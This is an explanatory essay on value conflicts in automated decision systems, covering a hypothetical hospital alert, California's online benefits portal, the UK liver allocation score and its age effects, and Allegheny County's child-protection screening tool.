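# Conflicts of values over well-intended AI and automated decision systems that affect lives and livelihoods

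## Who has a stake in an automated decision, and what they can disagree about

An automated decision system is software that makes, ranks or recommends decisions about people. These systems range from fixed scoring rules that a clerk could work out on paper to machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past records. Hospitals, benefit offices, courts and banks use them, often for purposes that hardly anyone opposes, such as treating the sick sooner or getting aid to families who qualify for it. People still disagree about them, sometimes because the software works badly, but often because of a value conflict, in which serving one thing people rightly care about means giving up some of another.

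An imaginary hospital admits 1,000 patients a month, 20 of whom will suddenly get much worse. A program computes a risk score from each patient's pulse, temperature and blood results, and pages a nurse when the score passes a set level, called the threshold. It sends 160 pages a month. In 16 of those cases the patient is getting worse, and early treatment saves two people a month who would otherwise have died. The other 144 pages are false positives, meaning that the system flagged a patient who was not getting worse. Every page takes a nurse away from other patients for 15 minutes, for a total of 40 hours a month. Four patients get worse without triggering a page, and these are called false negatives.

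The company that designed and built the program is its developer. The hospital is the operator, because it put the program to use and is responsible for it. The nurses are frontline workers, who carry out, explain or override the system's decisions. The patients are the affected persons, the people the system makes decisions about. The public also has a stake, because it pays for the hospital and includes its future patients. All of these are stakeholders, meaning anyone whose interests the system affects, whether or not they use it or were consulted. The roles can overlap. For example, a hospital that writes its own alert is both developer and operator.

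This alert only advises. A version that ordered the ward's patients for the doctor's round would rank, and one that discharged patients with low scores without anyone's approval would decide. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, draws a similar line between machines that aid a human decision and machines that substitute for one. A score estimating how likely a defendant is to commit another crime on bail aids the judge's decision, while the banking algorithms that have for years determined who qualifies for a mortgage substitute for a human one. As Chang notes, the judge may treat the score as settling the matter, ignore it, or do something in between, so a system's official description is a poor guide to how much it decides. A nurse ordered to answer every page has little room to disagree with one, and a ranking largely determines who gets a bed when there are only enough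 for the top five patients.

A well-intended system is one with a stated aim that most stakeholders endorse, though their motives may be more mixed. The hospital may hope that fewer emergencies will cut its bills, and the developer wants to sell the program elsewhere. Saving money is not disreputable, and it can pay for more nurses. Mixed motives start to matter when saving money conflicts with the stated aim, for instance when the hospital cuts the night shift on the grounds that the alert now monitors the patients.

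### Four kinds of disagreement

Suppose the nurses complain about the pager. What would help depends on what they are complaining about.

They may doubt that the alert works. Perhaps the figure of two lives a month comes from the developer, and the doctors would have spotted those patients anyway. This is a disagreement over facts, which a trial could settle by running the alert on half the wards and comparing the deaths.

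Or they may accept the figure but object that the hospital gets the credit while they do 40 hours of extra work. This is a disagreement over interests, meaning who benefits and who bears the burden. Adding another nurse to the shift or raising pay might resolve it, but better evidence of lives saved will not.

Nurses who are content with their pay and workload may still object on the patients' behalf. Answering pages takes time away from sitting with people who are frightened or dying, which a ward also owes its patients. This is a disagreement over values. A trial can't determine how much comfort to give up for a better chance of survival, so someone with the authority to decide must do so and give reasons. Such conflicts are common in care work. *Values of welfare technologies*, a study of Swedish care for older adults, cites Håkansson, who found a conflict in a municipal care project between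 a managerial outlook based on economic grounds and a caring outlook that put relationships and the needs of dependent people first.

Nurses and the developer can also both care about patient safety but disagree over how to achieve it. The developer wants a nurse paged within a minute of the score crossing the threshold, while the nurses rely on knowing their patients well enough to notice a change, which is harder when they are constantly interrupted. Resolving this kind of disagreement calls for someone to watch the nurses work and redesign the alert with them.

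Most real disputes mix these kinds of disagreement, and the parties sometimes have reason to present one kind as another. For example, an operator that does not want to discuss staffing can ask for more research, as if the dispute were only about facts.

### One value, two ways of serving it: a benefits office in California

Disagreement over how to carry out a shared value is the easiest of the four to miss. *Shared Values/Conflicting Logics* (Voida, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2014) documents a case in a California county of about three million people. It draws on interviews with six administrators and six "eligibility technicians", who decide whether applicants qualify for assistance. Their office handled applications from Benefits CalWIN, a web portal for food, medical and cash assistance that went live in January 2011. The portal only collected people's answers and fed them into the county's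 database, and technicians took over from there. County employees and community advocates both saw online applications as a way to reach the many residents who were not getting help they were legally entitled to.

The portal's front page invited people to apply, promised that it would be "fast and easy", and offered information about the programmes. The staff wanted the same things, which the researchers call access, efficiency and education, but they were still frustrated.

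On the portal, access meant submitting an application, but to the staff it meant getting a family through the whole procedure, including a telephone interview and proof of income and other documents. The portal was open all night, and one administrator described low-paid nurses applying at two in the morning after a shift. People ashamed to walk into a welfare office could stay away from it. The site advised that the process might take 10 to 20 minutes, and that people seeking food assistance had the right to submit just a name, address and signature. The staff welcomed all this, but none of the 12 reported ever receiving an online application with everything they needed. Many applicants believed they had finished when they clicked "submit", and some did not answer the calls and letters that followed. If the documents had not arrived after 30 days, the technicians had to deny the case.

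The effect on efficiency was also mixed. Names and numbers went into the database without retyping, which one technician said saved time, but much of the information was wrong. People reported their take-home pay when the rules called for pay before deductions. A technician could clear that up in a moment face to face, but now it took a string of missed calls. One technician thought the online process made the job at least twice as hard. For education, the portal offered a four-page document of definitions and rules, but the technicians wanted to see that people had understood. They used to hold up the quarterly report that recipients must file and circle the due date, which they could not do over the telephone. An administrator feared that people would be approved and then drop off the programme three months later.

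The evidence has limits. Voida and colleagues interviewed neither applicants nor the portal's developers, and they inferred the position built into the portal from its features and from what the staff said about it. Privacy rules kept them from watching anyone work, so "takes longer" is the staff's impression, not a measurement. The office was also under a hiring freeze in a recession, and one administrator cited 50 per cent more applications. Some of the complaints would apply to any remote application, since one sent by post also arrives without a person to question. Despite these limits, the pattern of the complaints holds. Staff who praised the portal's purpose, and much of its design, described in detail how it got in the way of that purpose.

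Design researchers have methods for listing stakeholders and their values in advance, but here a list would have shown only agreement. More evidence that the portal raised the number of applications would not have helped either, since the staff did not dispute it. Making every question compulsory would have suited the technicians but shut out applicants who have only ten minutes at two in the morning. A page after the "submit" button explaining that an interview and a request for documents would follow might have served both sides with little extra work, but it takes someone who knows both ends of the process to think of it.

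### Values without a fixed exchange rate

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969) that where people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means, and these are technical, "capable of being settled by experts or machines". He would not have expected trouble in that office. One could defend him by saying that the county's staff and the portal's designers used the same word for different goals, since getting an application in is different from getting a family fed. That defense has some merit, but it implies that people agree on ends much less often than they seem to, which leaves correspondingly little for machines to settle.

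The Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library describes *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin's 1958 lecture, as the most discussed and most contested of his texts, and notes that readers have found parts of it ambiguous or inconsistent. Its central claim, value pluralism, is fairly clear: people have many goals, these goals compete, and not all of them can be measured on a common scale. Berlin rejects the monist view that all true values must fit together in the end. He argues that nothing guarantees such a fit and that ordinary experience speaks against it, because people keep having to choose between equally ultimate ends, such as liberty and equality. In his view, sacrificing liberty for equality may be right, but it is still a loss of liberty, and calling it a gain in some other kind of freedom only confuses matters. In *On the Pursuit of the Ideal*, an address that The New York Review of Books printed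 in 1988, Berlin distinguishes pluralism from the relativism that treats such choices as matters of taste ("I prefer coffee, you prefer champagne"). He argues that people can understand values they do not put first, and can balance claims case by case, beginning with a duty to avoid extremes of suffering. He concedes that this is a flat answer. It also gives the hospital no procedure for deciding how much weight to give comfort and survival.

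*Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) calls two things incommensurable when no common unit measures them, and incomparable when they cannot be ranked or related at all. Incommensurable things can still be comparable. A lifetime's achievement does more for a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie, though no unit measures both. The paper then argues that two options can compare in ways other than "better", "worse" and "equally good". Suppose the hospital considers a lower threshold. The alert would page 320 times a month instead of 160 and catch 18 of the 20 patients instead of 16, saving one more life every four months for another 40 hours of nursing a month. After long discussion the managers judge neither threshold better. The developer then improves the offer by cutting the time each page takes at the lower threshold from 15 minutes to 14, but the managers may still judge neither better.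 If the two thresholds had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it the better choice, so they were not equal. Chang calls this relation parity, meaning that the options differ in value but the difference does not favor either one.

Chang holds that when options are on a par, a rational person can commit herself to something one option offers rather than toss a coin, and the commitment gives her a reason she did not have before. This is persuasive for her main example, someone choosing between law and philosophy. It applies less easily to a hospital, which commits itself on behalf of patients and nurses who might have made the opposite commitment.

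The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) describes two objections to parity. Donald Regan holds that of any two sufficiently well-specified things, either one is better or they are precisely equal, and John Broome holds that in supposed cases of parity "better" is merely vague, as "bald" is. Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity. It imagines a line of ever less creative sculptors, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly worse than Mozart, and reasons that no small step along the line could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Elson's *Heaps and Chains* (2014) objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable", much as the old puzzle about removing sand from a heap grain by grain relies on the vagueness of "heap". The dispute matters less than it may seem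 for someone who has to set a threshold. The economist Amartya Sen's standard, which the encyclopedia also describes, requires only that the chosen option be no worse than any other, and an option on a par with its rival meets it.

A budget-holder may find all of this irrelevant, because every decision implies an exchange rate between nursing time and lives. The lower threshold takes 40 extra nursing hours a month and saves a life every four months, or 160 hours per life. A hospital that rejects it has valued those 160 hours above a life, even if nobody said so. If the same hospital spends 500 hours per life saved on another ward, it could save more people with the same staff by moving hours from that ward to support the lower threshold.

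The arithmetic is right, and it gives operators a good reason to calculate and publish such figures, but it does not show that there was a correct figure to find. One decision reveals only which side of 160 hours the hospital chose, and an equally careful hospital could choose the other. Pluralism still rules out some choices, since a threshold that produced more pages and caught fewer patients would be worse. Switching freely between thresholds can also leave a hospital worse off. It might start with the lower threshold and the 14-minute page, switch to the higher threshold, and later return to the lower one with the 15-minute page. Each switch is between options on a par, yet the hospital ends up with a worse version of what it had. The encyclopedia lists this as a standard objection to parity, and Chang's idea of commitment is one answer to it.

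A program that acts on a score needs a number for its threshold, so software makes the implied rate hard to avoid. In a Cherwell interview (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), Chang says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts value, and she wants machines to recognise such choices and hand them to people. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once cannot identify incommensurable options. In the hospital, though, someone made the hard choice earlier, when setting the threshold for paging the nurse. Each page just sends the nurse to the bedside, so a person who reviews only individual pages will never face that choice. Fest, Meijer and colleagues, in *Responsibility in Algorithmic Practice*, note that some scholars think the power to weigh public values is passing to data scientists and developers. Fest and colleagues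 knew of no empirical study of how data scientists use that power, and set out to interview those working for the Dutch National Police.

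## What to maximise when there is not enough for everyone: liver transplants in the UK

At the end of March 2025, 584 adults in the UK were on the active waiting list for a liver, according to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity (*Potential for hundreds more liver transplants*, 2026). Some people die before a liver arrives, so deciding who is offered one first partly determines who lives. Since March 2018, an automated decision system called the National Liver Offering Scheme has made many of these decisions. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, developed and operates the system. The agency's stated aims for it are more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list (NHS Blood and Transplant, *National Liver Offering Scheme*).

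Hardly anyone opposes either of those. The dispute is over the system's objective, the quantity its developer built it to maximise or minimise.

Before 2018 a liver went first to the local transplant centre, whose doctors usually gave it to their sickest patient. They measured sickness by UKELD, a score that uses blood tests to predict how soon a patient will die without a transplant. Patients generally need a score of at least 49 to join the list. Because each centre chose among its own patients, someone in Leeds could die waiting while a less sick patient in Birmingham got a liver.

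### Need, utility and benefit

The agency considered three aims for the new scheme, which the British Liver Trust explains in its guide for patients. Under "need", the liver goes to the patient who would die soonest without it. Under "utility", it goes to the patient who would live longest after the operation. Under "benefit", it goes to the patient whose life it would extend the most, which means comparing each patient's prospects with and without a transplant. Each aim can lead to a different choice of patient, as in this invented example, where the figures are the months each patient can expect to live out of the next 60.

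| Patient | Without the liver | With the liver | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 36 | 33 |
| B | 24 | 54 | 30 |
| C | 6 | 48 | 42 |

Patient A would get the liver under a rule based on need, B under one based on utility and C under one based on benefit. A has the least time to wait for another liver. A sickest-first rule is also easy to understand and relies on something doctors can predict, and most countries use it. B would live longest with the liver but could manage for two years without it. Benefit seems like the obvious compromise because C gains the most, but it requires two predictions for each patient, and the one about life after surgery is hard to get right. It also treats a month of one person's life as interchangeable with a month of another's.

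According to NHS Blood and Transplant's current policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the agency asked a working unit in November 2013 to find the rule that would give the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival, counted from the day a patient joins the list. A year later the unit recommended benefit. The starting point matters because a rule judged only on survival after surgery would favour people like B, since deaths on the waiting list would not count against it. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a 2023 review, notes that British policy is to count from registration.

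The agency's statisticians compared the options by simulating 2013, a year with 1,287 registrations and 629 donors. NHS Blood and Transplant's slides for the scheme's launch, *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, give the results.

| Rule | Patients who died or became too ill | Expected patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Old scheme | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

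Benefit performed best, and the agency forecast that it would cut deaths from 93 to 48 a year, saving 45 lives. But need would have saved just as many lives and produced 606 of the 681 extra patient-years, or 89 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from applying a better forecast of who is about to die to the whole list. Choosing benefit over need raises total patient-years by little more than 1 per cent. Utility did worse than need even on years of life, because it gives livers to people who would have survived for some time anyway. The patient-years are predictions, so any errors in the statistical models carry over into the comparison.

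### How the score works

The scheme ranks adults and larger children waiting for a planned transplant. Some patients come ahead of them, including those with sudden liver failure and those who need several organs at once. The scheme covers only livers from donors who died after a brain injury. If the donor died because the heart stopped, the liver still goes to the local centre, whose doctors choose the patient.

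When a liver reaches the planned list, the software first makes a random draw. There is a 90 per cent chance that the liver goes to someone with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. Otherwise it goes to someone with one of several other conditions, known as variant syndromes, and the software ranks those patients by waiting time.

Among patients with chronic disease or cancer, the software excludes anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms and applies rules about blood groups. It then calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each remaining patient from 16 facts about the patient, such as age, diagnosis and blood results, and six about the donor.

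The agency fitted one statistical model to the records of past patients on the waiting list. It predicts the patient's chance of being alive on each day of the next five years without a transplant, and the sum of those daily chances is the expected number of days alive. Suppose the chance is 100 per cent for the first 500 days, 50 per cent for the next 500, and zero after that. The patient can then expect 500 + 250 = 750 days. A second model, which the agency fitted to past transplants, makes the same calculation for life with this particular liver. The score is the difference:

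score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without it

Both terms cover the same five years, or 1,825 days. If the patient in the example can expect to live 1,550 of those days with the liver, the score is 800. On a graph of the two survival curves, the score is the area between them.

The software calculates each patient's score to five decimal places and offers the liver to the patient with the highest score. That patient's doctors have 45 minutes to accept or decline. A patient's score changes from one liver to the next because the donor's characteristics affect the second prediction.

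The score decides who gets the liver in only a minority of transplants. UK surgeons carried out 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 2,389 of the livers, a little over a third, went to patients with chronic disease or cancer after a named offer. That count leaves out a few months in 2020 when the agency suspended such offers because of the pandemic.

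### Why older patients come first

In May 2024 researchers published a modelling study of how the score treats people of different ages. They used records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002. Of these, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough to qualify for the list. The researchers combined the records with representative synthetic data and calculated what the scheme would predict for each person. These are the medians:

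| | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Expected days with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Expected days without one | 263 | 861 |
| Benefit score | 1,317 | 706 |

The two groups were equally sick by UKELD, but the older group's score was almost twice as high. Subtracting the median forecast of survival without a transplant from the median forecast with one gives 1,336 days for the older group and 712 for the younger. These figures differ slightly from the reported scores because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians. The difference between the groups' forecasts without a transplant accounts for 598 days of the 624-day gap.

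The effect was large enough to outweigh urgency as usually understood. Some older patients could reach a score that made an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The scores that the United States and the Eurotransplant countries use did not favour older patients in this way.

This alone does not prove the scheme unfair. If two people have the same blood results but the older one will die 600 days sooner, the older one is in greater need, and UKELD did not detect that. The Edinburgh researchers also report that after 2018 death rates evened out across the age range, as more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones. On that reading, the scheme ended a disadvantage that older people had suffered for years.

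A lot therefore depends on whether the 861-day figure is right, and the researchers suspected biases in the waiting-list data. Such a bias could arise, for example, because a patient's waiting-list record ends on the day of the transplant, so nobody finds out how long that patient would have lived without it. If doctors before 2018 tended to operate sooner on their sickest young patients, the young people who remained on the list were unusually robust. A model fitted to their records would overestimate how long other young patients will live without a transplant. Statisticians can correct for some of this bias, but only with information in the registry.

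The five-year limit also means that the score leaves out most of the years of life a transplant adds, which disadvantages the young most. With a transplant, both groups can expect to be alive for 86 to 88 per cent of the five years, so this half of the score hardly distinguishes between them. NIHR Cambridge BRC's *Patients better off accepting a ‘poorer quality’ liver than waiting* (2024) puts the average gain from a liver transplant at 17 to 22 years.

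Suppose that a 66-year-old will live nine months without a liver and 12 years with one, and that a 32-year-old will live two and a half years without a liver and 30 years with one. The years of life that each gains depend on how far ahead the score looks:

| Years counted | 66-year-old's gain | 32-year-old's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.25 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.25 | 7.5 |
| 15 | 11.25 | 12.5 |
| 30 | 11.25 | 27.5 |

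Over five years the 66-year-old comes first, and over 30 years the 32-year-old gains more than twice as much. The order switches only when the count passes 13 years and nine months, so doubling the horizon to ten years would make no difference to these two. (With real patients the change would be more gradual, since some would die early.)

A longer horizon has its own drawbacks. Follow-up data would take 20 years to collect, and surgery changes in the meantime. A lifetime count could also push older people down almost every ranking, and it ignores the livers that will become available later. If a second liver arrives in a year's time, giving the first one to the 66-year-old can save both people, whereas giving it to the younger patient means the 66-year-old dies three months before the second arrives. This is a good reason to treat the older patient first, provided that the younger one does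 get a liver later. That may take years if new patients with high scores keep joining the list.

### Fewer deaths, and what they leave out

The main published evidence in the scheme's favour is that fewer people died on the waiting list in its first two years (p < 0.0001, meaning that a difference this large would very rarely arise by chance alone). This comes from *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), which compared registry data from before and after the launch. Survival from the date of listing also rose (p = 0.005), and survival after the operation did not get worse. Allen and Taylor work for the agency, so the agency was partly assessing its own system.

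Later results are more mixed. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list. According to the NHS Blood and Transplant review of October 2025, the figure has since varied between 6 and 12 per cent from year to year. The two-year figure was 12 to 14 per cent before the scheme and has been 9 to 14 per cent since. The pandemic probably explains some of the variation, because four centres temporarily stopped all adult transplants in the winter of 2020–21. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

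These figures all compare results before and after the change, and the agency introduced the national list and the benefit score together, so they can't show which of the two saved lives. The 2013 simulation gives some reason to think that a national list ranked by need would have done about as well.

Seven patient charities sent a joint response to the agency's review in April 2025 (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025), and 103 people signed it within a week. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. The charities accepted that fewer people now die waiting. They asked the agency to reconsider how the score weighs age, to look beyond five years, and to take quality of life into account. They attribute the five-year limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began.

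The score gives every day alive the same value, including days on the waiting list. One patient who got a liver at 39 had waited more than three years, and by the second year was too ill to work or do anything except nap on the sofa. "I wasn't living; I was existing," the patient wrote. Others described suicidal thoughts, or constant itching that made sleep almost impossible. The present formula lowers a patient's score if they are likely to survive a long time in this state.

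If each day on the waiting list counted as half a day, the older group's benefit, using the Edinburgh medians, would rise to about 1,468 days and the younger group's to about 1,143. The gap would shrink from 624 days to 325. If waiting days did not count at all, the older group would still be 26 days ahead, because the five-year limit leaves little difference between the groups after a transplant. Discounting all patients' waiting days equally would therefore narrow the gap but keep the older group first, unless the agency also extended the five-year limit.

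This is a conflict of values as well as a flaw in the formula. Giving a liver to a patient who has been miserable for years may mean that another patient dies without one. Better predictions would not settle who should get it, just as they would not settle the choice between comfort and survival on the hospital ward. The charities acknowledged that comparing quality of life across different liver diseases is hard.

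They also asked for independent experts to check the formula and for the agency to explain how much each factor counts. The scheme had had problems before. In September 2019, an untested change was introduced into the liver software along with updates to the kidney and pancreas schemes. It altered how many named patients appeared in the rankings, and the agency took eight days to remove it. In a 2020 paper, NHS Blood and Transplant said that the scheme's monitoring committee had raised concerns about the number of offers to people with liver cancer. In 2022, some patients with PSC reported being told that the scheme disadvantaged people with their disease, according to PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme patient survey*, though the committee had flagged no such problem.

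PSC Support agreed with the scheme's objective before the launch. Its *New liver offering scheme proposed* called benefit the best model to use, but objected that the agency would assess utility at only five years.

### The review of 2025 and what followed

The review committee's draft recommendations of September 2025 went a long way towards meeting the charities' complaints. As quoted in the charity's reply, PSC Support's *NLOS*, they included:

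- a needs-based score, with measures of quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- an appeals process for patients who want to challenge their priority
- a tool with which patients and other stakeholders could calculate scores.

The 2013 simulation suggests that allocating livers by need instead of benefit would lose very few years of life. The change might also do very little for younger patients. The simulation defined need using the agency's model of survival without a transplant, which includes age as a factor, and that model's forecast accounts for nearly all of the age gap in the Edinburgh study. A needs-based score that kept this forecast would favour older people about as strongly as the present score does. For someone with PSC, the recommendation about age probably matters more than the move from benefit to need.

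It is hard to decide how to adjust for age. If older patients do die sooner at the same UKELD, a score that ignores this will let more of them die. If the difference comes from biased records, a score that includes it will keep younger people waiting for no good reason. The draft also conceded a lack of validated tools for measuring quality of life in this setting, so that part of the new score may take time.

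PSC Support welcomed the draft but complained about the delay in making adjustments that the agency's advisers had already agreed, which were still not in place after more than five years. The charity also asked the agency to let local doctors keep choosing who gets the livers outside the scheme until a new system has proved fair. Some people with PSC had relied on those livers, because doctors could give them to patients who had missed out under the scoring system.

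The committee finished its work by the end of 2025. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe is a co-author of the Edinburgh study, and Mumford heads the agency's statistical work on donation and transplantation. Her department was already examining the effects the recommendations would have, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025).

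The benefit score nevertheless seems to have remained in use throughout 2026. NHS Blood and Transplant's procedure *Registration process for non-standard liver indication requests* (2026), which took effect on 17 March, keeps the existing priority tiers, and the agency adds points to put certain patients in the right order. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a 2026 research paper, and the agency's own page both describe the benefit score as the current method.

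On 2 December 2026 the same agency announced that, from the following week, children would get much higher priority for adult donor hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that doctors and families had protested because children were waiting five times as long as adults. The heart reform moves one group up a queue, while the liver reform requires a new formula, new data on patients' lives and new software.

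### Why scarcity widens the gap

Even a perfectly accurate score, with an objective that everyone accepted, could leave large differences between groups. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows how such differences can follow from the arithmetic of ranking. It compares two simple ways of distributing a scarce resource among categories of people.

Under strict ranking, officials serve everyone in the top category, then everyone in the next, until they run out. Let B be the number of livers, n the number of people in a category, and A the number of people in all the categories above it. Each person's chance of getting a liver is then:

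- 1, if A + n ≤ B (there is enough for the whole category)
- (B − A) / n, if A < B < A + n (supply runs out partway through)
- 0, if A ≥ B (nothing is left).

Under weighted shares, every category gets a fixed fraction of the supply. If a category has weight w, and all the weights add up to W, each person in that category has a chance of wB / (nW), capped at 1.

The UK scheme uses both strict ranking and a weighted random draw. It ranks people with chronic disease or cancer individually, so each patient is in effect their own category. The draw gives people with variant syndromes a 10 per cent share, up from 3 per cent at the launch.

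In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, half are older and half are younger. The top category contains 35 older and 5 younger patients, and the lower category the other 15 older and 45 younger patients. In the weighted version, the top category gets 60 per cent of the livers and the lower category 40 per cent. The table gives each group's chance of a transplant and the ratio of the older group's chance to the younger group's.

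| Livers | Strict: older / younger | Ratio | Weighted: older / younger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 85% / 55% | 1.5 | 84% / 52% | 1.6 |
| 40 | 70% / 10% | 7 | 50% / 30% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 35% / 5% | 7 | 25% / 15% | 1.7 |

Under strict ranking, the two groups' chances of getting a liver differ by 30 percentage points whether there are 70 livers or 20. But an older patient's chance is one and a half times a younger patient's with 70 livers, and seven times with 20. The ratio rises because, with 70 livers, younger patients get most of theirs through the lower category, which loses livers first when supply falls. Below 40 livers the ratio stops rising, because it then depends only on the make-up of the top category. If that category contained 39 older patients and one younger one, the ratio would reach 39.

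Weighted shares keep the ratio nearly constant because the lower category always gets some livers. With 70 livers, the top category's share is 42, two more than it can use, and in Moon and Guha's simplified model those two go unused. Sharing also reduces the total days of life gained. When there are 20 livers, eight go to people with lower scores. If a liver adds 1,300 days of life in the top category and 700 in the lower one, those eight add 4,800 fewer days, or about 13 years, than they would in the top category. A lottery would close the gap between the groups entirely but lose even more days of life, since a patient with three months to live would have the same chance as one with two years.

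Moon and Guha argue that officials and applicants may judge the same system differently because they look at different measures. In one example, 40 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another get help. A small increase in supply raises the rates to 41 and 2 per cent. The gap is still 39 points, but the ratio falls from 40 to about 20. They also apply both rules to shelter data from a large North American city, assuming that families get priority over single adults. If there is housing for only 5 per cent of people, strict ranking gives refugees a 5.5 per cent chance and everyone else 4.4 per cent. An official may consider a difference of about one point acceptable, while someone who is not a refugee sees that refugees have a 26 per cent better chance. With weights of 70 and 30 per cent, that advantage falls to 13 per cent.

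Their claim that people experience the ratio is plausible, but they did not test it. The ratio can also mislead. In the liver example, it stays at 7 when supply drops from 40 to 20, even though everyone's chances halve, and a younger patient would surely care more about the lower chance than about the ratio. The model also covers only one round of allocation, whereas the liver scheme ranks patients again for every donor, and patients move up as they get sicker. For a young patient, a low rank usually means years of waiting rather than a final refusal.

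More livers would ease the conflict, and the UK may soon have them. British Liver Trust's *New Pilot Assessment and Recovery Centres could save hundreds of lives* (2026) describes pilot centres that use machines to preserve and test donated organs. The centres could allow another 200 liver transplants a year. Older patients would benefit more at first. In the example, going from 20 livers to 40 raises an older patient's chance by 35 percentage points and a younger patient's by 5. Younger patients start to catch up only when there are enough livers for everyone in the top category.

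## Predicting a stand-in for harm: child protection screening in Allegheny County

The agency behind the liver score can check its forecasts against reliable hospital records of whether patients are alive. Child protection agencies have no comparable record of harm, because much abuse and neglect never comes to officials' notice. A model for finding children in danger therefore has to predict some event that officials do record. That event is a proxy, a recorded stand-in for something important that nobody can measure directly.

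Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016 its Department of Human Services has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the first predictive model of its kind in child protection, to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the development team, which included Emily Putnam-Hornstein, then at the University of Southern California.

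### From a telephone call to a score

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes what happens when someone reports a family. State staff first sort the report by type. The law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse, so the tool plays no part in those decisions. The county may dismiss the other reports, most of which allege neglect.

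A call screener reads the allegation and looks up the children and adults in the county's Data Warehouse, which links child welfare files with arrest records and data from other public services. The screener also runs the tool, which shows a score from 1 to 20. A supervisor makes the final decision on whether to investigate. If there is an investigation, another caseworker visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and has to finish within 60 days. In severe cases, a court orders the child into foster care.

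The model estimates each child's chance of removal from the home within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes this event as a safety problem serious enough for a judge to order the child out of the home. The developers ranked children from reports made between 2010 and 2014 by their estimated chance and divided the list into 20 equal groups, so a score of 20 puts a child level with the top 5 per cent of that list. The score is a rank, but it is easy to misread as a probability. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) gives the probabilities of removal for a similar tool that Vaithianathan's group built for a county in Colorado: under 0.5 per cent for a score of 1, 14 per cent for a 15 and 48 per cent for a 20.

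In 2023 Gerchick and colleagues audited the Allegheny tool for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation. Their paper, *The Devil is in the Details*, describes the thresholds then in use. If anyone in the household scored 18 or more and any child was under 16, the county investigated unless a supervisor overrode the default. If every score was 12 or lower and every child was at least seven, the tool recommended dismissing the report. In all other cases it made no recommendation.

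One child's high score was therefore enough to classify the whole family as high risk. In the audit's example, a report concerns a five-year-old with a score of 5, whose siblings, aged 10 and 15, have scores of 10 and 18. The family counts as high risk because of the eldest child, whom the caller may not have mentioned. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this household rule to the county's past reports, 33 per cent of households with a Black member counted as high risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households. The difference between the two groups was much smaller when each child kept a separate score.

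### Removal as a proxy for harm

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the page on which the county explains the tool to the public, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. In an earlier version of the page, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote of "future involvement in child welfare". The earlier wording was more accurate. Before a removal can happen, somebody has to report the family, a screener has to send an investigator, the investigator has to find danger, and a judge has to agree. Harm makes each of these steps more likely, but it isn't the only thing that does:

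chance of removal = (chance of serious harm × chance that officials find it and act) + (chance of no serious harm × chance that officials remove the child anyway)

Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 children each, and that 100 in each suffer serious harm. Officials watch the first neighbourhood closely and remove 60 of the 100. In the second they remove 30. Nobody removes a child by mistake. A model that predicts removal perfectly will give the first neighbourhood a risk of 6 per cent and the second 3 per cent, although the children are equally unsafe. Checking the model against removal records will not expose the problem, because removals are twice as common in the first neighbourhood.

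Something like this probably happens in practice. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research in Michigan by Baron and others, which found that reports about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to end in foster care than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19 per cent of that difference. If Allegheny resembles Michigan, most of the unwarranted gap arises after the screening decision, in the investigations and removals that produce the outcome the model predicts.

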